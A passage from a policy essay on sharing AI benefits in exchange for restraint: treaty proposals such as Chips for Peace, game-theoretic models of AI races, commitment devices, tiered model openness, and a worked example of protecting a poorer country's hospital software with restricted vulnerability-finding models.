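*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) applies the nuclear bargain to AI most directly. O'Keefe, who also led the work on the windfall clause, wants the United States and its allies to offer benefits to countries that regulate frontier AI and keep high-risk models from nonmembers. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement and a joint AI project for American allies. Dennis and colleagues describe a more openly strategic use of sharing, in which a leading state offers other states benefits so that they don't pursue risky AI projects themselves. Stauffacher proposes a narrower treaty under the United Nations.

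| Proposal | Who gives what | In return for what restraint | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The states that gain most from AI give cash, cheap access to models or technical help | National safety rules, and keeping high-risk models from nonmembers | International inspectors, reviews by other members, intelligence |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing states allow large purchases of advanced chips | Safety rules certified by an international agency | A chip registry, random audits, later features on the chips |
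| Allied project | The United States and its partners share models they train together | Riskiest training only at secure joint sites | Shared risk assessments and monitoring of licensed users |
| Strategic sharing by the United States | Aid, supervised or older models, defensive technology, military protection | Help with controls, or a halt to dangerous AI development | Inspections and mutual checks, with benefits delivered in stages |
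| UN treaty on extreme risks | Richer states and development banks pay for computing power and open models | Binding limits on the most capable systems | A UN scientific panel reviews which systems are covered; common tests are voluntary |

O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive the benefits to help design them, since some may prefer cash and others models that work in their languages. Members that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe's main worry about sharing is that a country could accept computing power or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe also admits that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies, and even more lenient with AI projects they run themselves.

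The Secure Chips Agreement offers less than it seems to, because its main benefit is permission to buy chips that members would otherwise withhold. That permission is valuable to the United Arab Emirates, which can afford huge data centers, but nearly worthless to Malawi. The agreement would still give importing countries a lasting reason to comply, because chips go out of date within a few years and no country could stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Belfield would start with a registry based on reports from six companies, and estimates that the controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips. China could in principle regain access by accepting the same inspections as everyone else, an option it lacks under current export controls.

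Belfield compares the joint project to the program that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies received technology and contracts according to how much they paid. Partners could use the resulting models through a central service, or licensed organizations in each country could hold the weights under supervision. Belfield considers various voting rules but expects the United States to make the decisions, with allies able to object or leave. The project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so a threat to leave would be serious if it came from a partner that paid for much of it or supplied essential chipmaking equipment. The project would exclude most poor countries, although Belfield sees a moral case for sharing with them too.

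Under the strategic version, the United States could use benefits to recruit countries that help enforce chip controls, or to persuade a competitor to slow down so that American developers have more time for safety work. But a government that expects a reward for giving up a frontier AI program might start one just to get the reward.

Stauffacher models his treaty on the rules for large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and kept control over the rest. His binding rules would apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations that also show exceptional capabilities. The treaty would let other countries adapt and share open models below that level, such as Switzerland's Apertus. But as training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less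 computation, so the UN panel would have to keep revising the threshold. Voluntary tests are also a weak way to check whether a developer has obeyed a binding limit.

In most of these proposals, the countries that would receive benefits are not the ones whose AI development most needs limits. Malawi, for example, has no frontier developer to restrain. It can refuse to host smuggled chips or a company fleeing regulation, and its support makes a treaty look less like a private arrangement among rich countries. Both are useful, but they are worth less to the United States than a Chinese promise to stop a dangerous training run.

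### What sharing does to a race

Shared benefits could also reduce the danger of a race between states that do have frontier developers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses game theory to study two states competing to deploy a powerful technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes this approach as combining the fear that drives an arms race with the prize for being first in a patent race.

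In each round, both states may learn more about the technology. Each then either deploys it now or waits until it can do so more safely. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but a higher chance of causing a disaster that harms both. If there is a disaster, both states score −1. Otherwise, the winner scores 0 and the loser scores −*e*, where *e* is again the enmity between them, or how much each minds losing.

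A simpler, one-round version shows how sharing can help or hurt. Suppose the trailing state can launch its technology immediately, with probability *p* of winning and probability *d* of causing a disaster. If neither happens, or if it doesn't launch, the leader wins. Holding back gives the trailing state a score of −*e*, while launching gives it −*d* − (1 − *p* − *d*)*e* on average. It will therefore launch if *e* is greater than *d*/(*p* + *d*).

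| Situation of the state that is behind | *e* | *p* | *d* | It launches if *e* is above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 0.80 | Holds back |
| Leader shares technology | 0.5 | 30% | 20% | 0.40 | Launches, with a 20% chance of disaster |
| Leader shares technology and winnings | 0.3 | 30% | 20% | 0.40 | Holds back |
| Leader also shares some safety knowledge | 0.3 | 30% | 10% | 0.25 | Launches, with a 10% chance of disaster |
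| Bitter rival, far behind | 0.9 | 5% | 20% | 0.80 | Launches, with a 20% chance of disaster |
| Bitter rival that has caught up and can launch safely | 0.9 | 30% | 2% | 0.06 | Launches, with a 2% chance of disaster |

In the second row, shared technology tempts a state to gamble when it would otherwise have given up. In the third, shared winnings, such as those from a windfall clause, reduce the same state's enmity enough that it no longer thinks the gamble is worthwhile. Sharing winnings is safer than sharing technology because it reduces *e* without increasing *p*, unless the recipient spends the money on its own AI program.

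The fourth row shows why partial safety improvements can be risky. Safety knowledge halves the risk of each launch, but it also makes launching attractive to a state that had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in their full model. With enmity at 0.3 and the other assumptions of one of their examples, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster, and neither does if the chance is above about 20%.

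Helping the weaker of two bitter rivals catch up can make the race between them safer. A state that fears losing may launch even a poor version of its technology, and better knowledge lets it compete with less risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this happens when enmity is high and the weaker state already has a reasonable chance of winning. When enmity is moderate or that chance is small, catching up makes a disaster more likely. A government would therefore have to judge its rival's fear and ability to know whether sharing technology would help, and it could easily misjudge either. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing the enmity may work better than changing the gap in capability.

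In the simplified AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were also more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. Governments have more to lose than players in an experiment, but also more reason to fear a rival's victory.

### Why cash may be harder to promise

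Sharing winnings works only if the other state believes it will receive them. Stafford and Trager examine this problem in a second model, in which two states make a series of small discoveries until one reaches "transformative AI". Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries that will take. The leader can offer the other state cash or technology in exchange for stopping its research.

If the leader makes regular cash payments to a rival state to pause its research, the leader's advantage keeps growing. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was five discoveries ahead, because its rival could no longer catch up. The rival expects this and plans to resume research when the gap reaches four, while it still has a chance. The leader then sees no reason to keep paying at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so neither side wants to sign. A single large payment at the start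 also fails, because the recipient can take the money and continue its research.

Sharing technology can solve the problem by keeping the gap between the two states constant. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, and the other state does no research of its own. If the leader stops sharing, the other state is still close enough to start racing again, and the leader knows this. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, this deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the other state prefers to race for first place, and if the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers to stop sharing.

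Stafford and Trager also find cases where both cash and technology work as payment, and some where only cash does. Only technology works when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away. That was a fair description of AI when they wrote in 2022, but it may not be now. They also assume that the technology the leader shares carries no further risk of accidents because the leader has already tested it, but a dangerous AI model can still cause harm after someone else has used it.

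Sharing benefits safely involves a trade-off. Cash spreads less capability than technology, but a leader may stop paying because the recipient has no way to retaliate. Sharing technology makes the promise easier to believe because it leaves the recipient strong enough to be dangerous. Most poor countries could not join a frontier race in either case, so a purely self-interested leader would have no reason to pay them. These countries would have to rely on other things they can offer or on the moral arguments for sharing.

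### Broken promises and pressure

Governments have broken promises of this kind even without a technology that made them unbeatable. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but no one could make the United States keep its side of the deal. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored the sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

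Dependence can make a recipient easier to pressure. The United States had signed a decades-long agreement to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but after India's 1974 nuclear test it passed a law under which it demanded inspections of all Indian nuclear facilities. India refused, and in 1982 France took over as supplier. Americans could describe this as enforcing non-proliferation, while Indians could say the United States had changed the terms after India built the power station. A country that depends on an American AI model could face similar demands.

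Some of the devices that could make promises more reliable protect the recipient, while others protect both sides:

- **Small steps.** Each side does a little before the other does more. A country could suspend a training program without dismantling it, and restart it if the promised money did not arrive.
- **Money held by a third party.** The leader could deposit $100 billion abroad, and a neutral manager could release $10 billion for each year in which inspectors confirmed that the recipient had kept its promise. The leader could not simply stop paying, and the recipient would lose the rest if it cheated.
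- **A reserve supply.** The IAEA keeps low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their fuel supply for political reasons. An international body could similarly reserve computing power for hospitals and public services that lost access to a foreign model.
- **Shared control.** A recipient could hold a vote over large training runs, or the chips could require approval from several governments. This binds the leader most tightly, but it is power sharing, which a leading state is least likely to offer.

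Money held abroad is safer than a promise, but it can still be frozen, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both the manager and its host country would have to be willing to resist pressure from the leader. The uranium reserve holds only enough for about one large reactor, so it protects a country in an emergency but doesn't make it independent.

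None of these devices would bind a state that gained such an advantage from AI that others could no longer punish it. It could stop making deposits, ignore a vote and withdraw from a treaty with little consequence. Recipients therefore have good reason to demand much of the benefit before the leader reaches that point. The leader will want to pay later, because a recipient that has already been paid has less to lose by cheating. Annual payments that start immediately are a reasonable compromise, since each side then risks only about a year's worth of the bargain.

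### What governments have asked for and agreed

Governments have discussed shared benefits at length, but mostly without asking for limits on AI in return. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 names "shared benefits" as one of its three basic principles. Dennis and colleagues report that the initiative includes help with AI infrastructure in poorer countries and access to AI products and services. It also opposes efforts to obstruct other countries' AI development, which makes it partly an argument against American chip controls. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested basing it in Shanghai.

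China and the United States both have an obvious interest in winning support and customers. In 2024 an American partnership with technology companies pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries. The Trump administration has since put more effort into selling complete packages of American technology.

India put access at the center of the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's final declaration, which supports wider access to the basic resources for AI. The declaration is voluntary, so no country has to pay for anything. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. That would be less than 50 cents for each person living there. The fund could pay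 for several regional computing centers, but it would not persuade a government to give up a serious AI program.

The United Nations offers the widest forum for countries to bargain over AI limits and shared benefits. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven major AI initiatives outside the organization. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member, and an independent scientific panel to inform it. The Dialogue's tasks include discussing safe AI systems and the gaps between countries in AI capacity. Governments scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Stauffacher wants governments to use the Dialogue to negotiate limits and access together. But the General Assembly set it up for discussion, with no power to impose rules, and left military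 AI out of its mandate.

The United States is also reluctant to negotiate at the United Nations. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that his government rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the scientific panel's 40 members, while 117 voted in favor. A treaty without the United States could still help poorer countries pool computing power or pay for open models, but it would do little to limit frontier AI.

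A government can currently accept Chinese AI infrastructure, buy an American technology package and endorse the New Delhi declaration without promising to restrict any dangerous model. The American package comes closest to trading benefits for limits, because the buyer must follow export controls on the chips. But those controls protect the seller's technology and don't limit what the seller may build.

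## How could benefits be shared without spreading dangerous capabilities?

A country can often receive what a dangerous model produces, such as repaired software, without receiving the model itself, so no treaty is needed to stop the country from misusing the model.

Adan and colleagues define benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". Their framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also outlines prerequisites for readiness among Global Majority states. Redistribution is easily compatible with non-proliferation, but technology transfer is compatible only if someone decides which technology is safe to transfer.

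*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes four mechanisms proposed in September 2025 by participants in an Oxford workshop who contributed to the framework. First, India would lead a public infrastructure of shared datasets, efficient models and software interfaces, which other countries could adapt for health, farming and schools. It would also offer computing credits and train government teams. Second, Global Majority experts would report on which uses of AI help or harm people in their countries. Third, patent pools and special licenses would make proprietary AI easier to adapt, as similar arrangements did for medicines. Fourth, countries with the same needs, such as cloud computing or trained staff, would form coalitions regardless of bloc.

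Small models for crop advice or local languages carry little risk, so India could start on the first mechanism immediately. The patent proposal is weaker. A drug patent has to disclose how to make the drug, so a generic manufacturer with permission to use the patent has much of what it needs. AI developers keep their weights and training methods secret, and a patent pool would not require them to reveal either.

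Workshop participants also wanted governments to commit to open-weight models and responsible licenses, but a license does little to restrain someone who already has the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose license banned military use. Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

### How open should a model be?

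Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on evidence that a release is safe. Anyone could download a model that posed little risk. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, through an application process like UK Biobank's for health data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, an environment the provider controls, without receiving the weights. If no arrangement was safe, the developer would not release the model.

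Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to set the thresholds at which a model moves from one level to the next, but do not give test scores for them. The institutes would also test models against specific threats, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a step-by-step argument that the model is safe in precisely defined ways.

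Better safeguards could justify releasing a model more openly. Developers might erase dangerous knowledge from it, make its safeguards harder to remove, or encrypt the weights so that only authorized users can alter them. All of these methods are at an early stage. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. Testers should therefore retrain the model themselves before approving a release.

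A developer that is unsure should start with the sandbox, since even an approved researcher could leak a downloaded copy to everyone.

The levels also work only if most developers observe them. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. One company's caution may achieve little if another publishes a similar model. The higher scores do not establish that DeepSeek's model was more dangerous, however, because general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk.

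### Protecting a country's hospitals

Suppose a lower-income country has 200 public hospitals. They keep patient records in free open-source software, run some programs that the health ministry wrote, and use scanners whose manufacturers keep the code secret. Only vetted users can access the AI model that is best at finding software flaws.

| Form of help | What the hospitals get | Who gains the capability | What the giver can withdraw | Whom the country depends on |
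|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Staff, backups and safer logins | Nobody directly | Future payments | The donor, until the money is spent |
| Scanning and repair by the developer or a trusted body | Repaired software | Nobody new, if the findings stay secret | Future scans, but not finished repairs | Whoever does the scanning |
| Supervised access for a national security team | Checks on local programs and networks | One small team | Access, at any time | The developer and its government |
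| Delayed access after patching | Little at first, then use of the model | All customers, after the delay | Access, at any time | The developer and its government |
| Open weights | Full use, if they have the hardware and engineers | Everyone, including attackers | Nothing | Suppliers of hardware |

Cash would help more than it might seem to, because many attacks do not rely on unknown software flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better AI than attackers, reviews five cyber incidents involving critical infrastructure. It attributes all five wholly or mostly to mistakes in setting up systems, such as allowing remote logins without a second identity check. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek found no public reports of attackers exploiting flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records program, although researchers had found more than 200 such flaws in a decade. The ministry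 could therefore prevent many attacks with ordinary security work. But this evidence comes mostly from years when finding and exploiting a flaw took rare skill, and AI is making both easier.

The developer or a trusted body can scan software for flaws so that they can be fixed without sharing the model. In April 2026 Claude found a serious flaw in OpenMRS, medical-records software that many lower-income countries use. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CVX8213H · openmrs/openmrs-module-fhir2* (2026), an outside security firm told the maintainers on April 27, the maintainers released a repair on June 3, and the details became public on July 13. Hospitals could benefit without access to a model, but they had only 40 days to install the repair before anyone could read a full description of the flaw.

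A scanning body may not need the restricted model for much of this work. HIPAA Journal (2026) reports that an analysis of OpenEMR by the AI security company AISLE led to 39 security advisories in the first quarter of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. More than 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR. According to AISLE, the program's developers now run the company's tool on new code to catch flaws before they reach hospitals.

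The scanning body would find it harder to check the hospitals' scanners because their software is closed. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed software only where the company has permission to examine it. The health ministry could make such permission a condition of buying the machines.

A national security team with supervised access could check the ministry's own programs and how each hospital has set up its network, but the terms of access might not allow this. OpenAI limits Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders, to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. It also bars approved organizations from extending Daybreak to outside customers. A team that served 200 separate hospitals might break the rule on outside customers even if every hospital gave permission, so developers should make an exception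 for public bodies.

The team would also need skilled staff, which the country may not have. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends reaching important but poorly equipped organizations through outside providers, such as security firms. For the most dangerous models, it suggests that the operator keep the model to itself and use it to test other organizations' systems by attacking them on those organizations' behalf. A country could then benefit before it was ready to run the model safely.

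Delaying general access until software makers have fixed every known flaw would take too long. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws had been fixed. Even if maintainers made all those fixes in the seven months after the company announced Mythos Preview, fixing the rest at that pace would take about four more years. Open models would catch up long before then. A better rule would delay access until a short list of widely used programs had been fixed or a set date had arrived, whichever came first.

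Open weights would let the national team keep information about the hospitals' weaknesses at home, but attackers would get the same model.

The best choice depends on where repairs get held up. Suppose an older model finds 60% of the flaws in hospital software and a restricted model finds 90%. If software makers fix half of the flaws they hear about and hospitals install half of the fixes, the older model would lead to the removal of 15% of the flaws and the restricted model 22.5%. If extra funding raised the fixing and installation rates to 80% each, those figures would rise to about 38% and 58%. In this example, the funding achieves more than the better model does, and it also makes the better model more useful.

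The country should therefore ask first for scans of its software and money to install the repairs. It can add supervised access to the model once it has a team that can use it. The developer could end that access if someone misused it, and the repairs would stay in place. Dennis and colleagues similarly expect a full benefit-sharing scheme to combine several forms of help, with different organizations leading each one.

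### Who decides, and for how long

The hospitals' access depends on someone's judgment that the model is dangerous. A US executive order of June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing powerful models up to 30 days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that such reviews can be reasonable but objects to the White House's plan to keep the framework secret. De Mooy wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger a review. The government already publishes the encryption strengths and hardware speeds that trigger export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

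European law is more open about who has these powers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and test them under published legal rules. A public body should also set the thresholds for restricting a model, since a developer may gain or lose a great deal of money from its own decision. That body should include experts from countries without frontier developers, because their hospitals lose the benefits of a restricted model and may also suffer the attacks the restriction is meant to prevent.

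De Mooy would set a maximum length for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cited a legal power to stop it. This would prevent endless delays, but a slow reviewer could let a dangerous model out. The weights should never become public simply because a deadline has passed. A safer default would be a supervised service with safeguards, which the developer could withdraw.

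A restriction on using AI to find software flaws could last six months, since open models have recently needed about that long to catch up. It would then lapse unless the reviewer explained in writing whom it still protected. It should end sooner if an equally capable open model appeared. Restrictions on biology, where patching is impossible, may need to last longer.

An excluded hospital also needs a way to appeal. De Mooy proposes giving developers written reasons and an appeal to another authority, but does not propose the same for the people who want to use their models. De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations had access to restricted models in August 2026, with no published criteria for choosing them. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the American government would have to approve developers' lists of partners,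 although the White House called participation voluntary. A foreign ministry that is refused access may not know whether the company or the government refused it.

The appeal would have to be quick, because the restriction would be over by the time a hospital had waited six months for an answer. An independent panel could decide within 30 days, and it could order something between full access and none. For example, if it agreed that a ministry's computers were too insecure to use the model, it could order the developer to let a security firm run the model for the ministry.

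### What those kept out are owed

Compensating everyone for a restriction would be prohibitively expensive. If 300,000 organizations needed the withheld model, giving each a $50,000 audit by human experts instead would cost $15 billion.

A more realistic duty would be to protect essential services that the restriction leaves exposed, in the cheapest way that works. At the same price, auditing the 200 hospitals would cost $10 million. Repairing software that 100,000 clinics share, for the same $10 million, would cost a fund $100 per clinic. The fund should therefore repair shared software first and pay for individual audits where hospitals run programs that nobody else uses.

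A duty to compensate could discourage developers from imposing needed restrictions. Suppose withholding a model for six months costs a developer $200 million in sales, and compensation adds another $100 million. A developer willing to give up $200 million for safety might not give up $300 million, and it could avoid the entire cost by releasing the model.

Governments could charge every frontier developer the same share of its revenue, whether or not it restricted anything, so that releasing a dangerous model would not reduce a developer's bill. Restricting too much would not increase the bill either, so the expiry dates and appeals would have to prevent unnecessary restrictions. If a government ordered a restriction that the developer opposed, the government should pay for it.

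### Telling safety from self-interest

Safety restrictions can also be good for business. RUSI notes that giving the American government early access can help a developer win contracts and keep competitors out. Outsiders can examine how a company or government applies a restriction, even though they can't see its motives.

The most useful evidence of a developer's motive is its response to a request for a safer substitute. If it fears only that the hospitals might leak their access, it has no safety reason to refuse to scan their software for them. It might refuse because the work is expensive, but if it still refuses when the fund offers to pay, it probably has another motive. A government that offers to lift a restriction in return for an unrelated trade concession probably has another motive too.

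A safety restriction should also apply wherever the danger exists and end when the danger has passed. The June order against Fable 5 did badly on scope because it sorted people by nationality, but it did better on duration because the government lifted it after Anthropic added a safeguard. Governments often have mixed motives, and a rule that protects an American company's lead may also delay a cyberattack. In such cases, the reviewer should keep only the parts of the rule that safety alone would justify.

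### Dependence and general-purpose models

Even good substitutes would leave a country dependent on the foreigners who repair its software. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure. A continuity clause could require a scanning company to give a year's notice before stopping work. But the clause would not bind the company's government, which could order the company to stop without notice. The country would therefore also need trained staff and an older open model as a fallback.

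The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, skilled people and data to develop competitive frontier models. This would make them less dependent but would also create another developer of potentially dangerous models, and that developer would have to decide whom to exclude.

The objection is strongest when a country wants an AI industry. Receiving finished repairs won't teach it to build models. Training and rented computing power can help it build useful models, but not compete at the frontier. If it finds these substitutes inadequate, it may turn to open-weight models, as RUSI expects excluded countries to do. This gives developers that want their restrictions to last a practical reason to offer substitutes that people want.

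Another objection is that nobody can divide a general-purpose model neatly into safe and dangerous parts, since the skills needed to repair software can also be used to break it. The hospital scheme avoids this problem because the operator uses the whole model itself and passes on only the repairs.

Sharing finished products works when a few experts can do something once for many people, but it doesn't suit a teacher or a biologist who regularly needs to ask new questions. Most teachers can use a model with safeguards, because their questions rarely resemble an attacker's. Biologists' questions more often do, so biologists would need vetted access or a sandbox. Some would not get access, and no finished product could fully replace the research they were unable to do.

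A model that is safe by itself may become dangerous when people connect it to other models. De Mooy warns that risks increasingly come from groups of AI agents that share tools and information, which tests of a single model can miss. Reviewers would have to test the whole service and retest it when the developer connected it to new tools.
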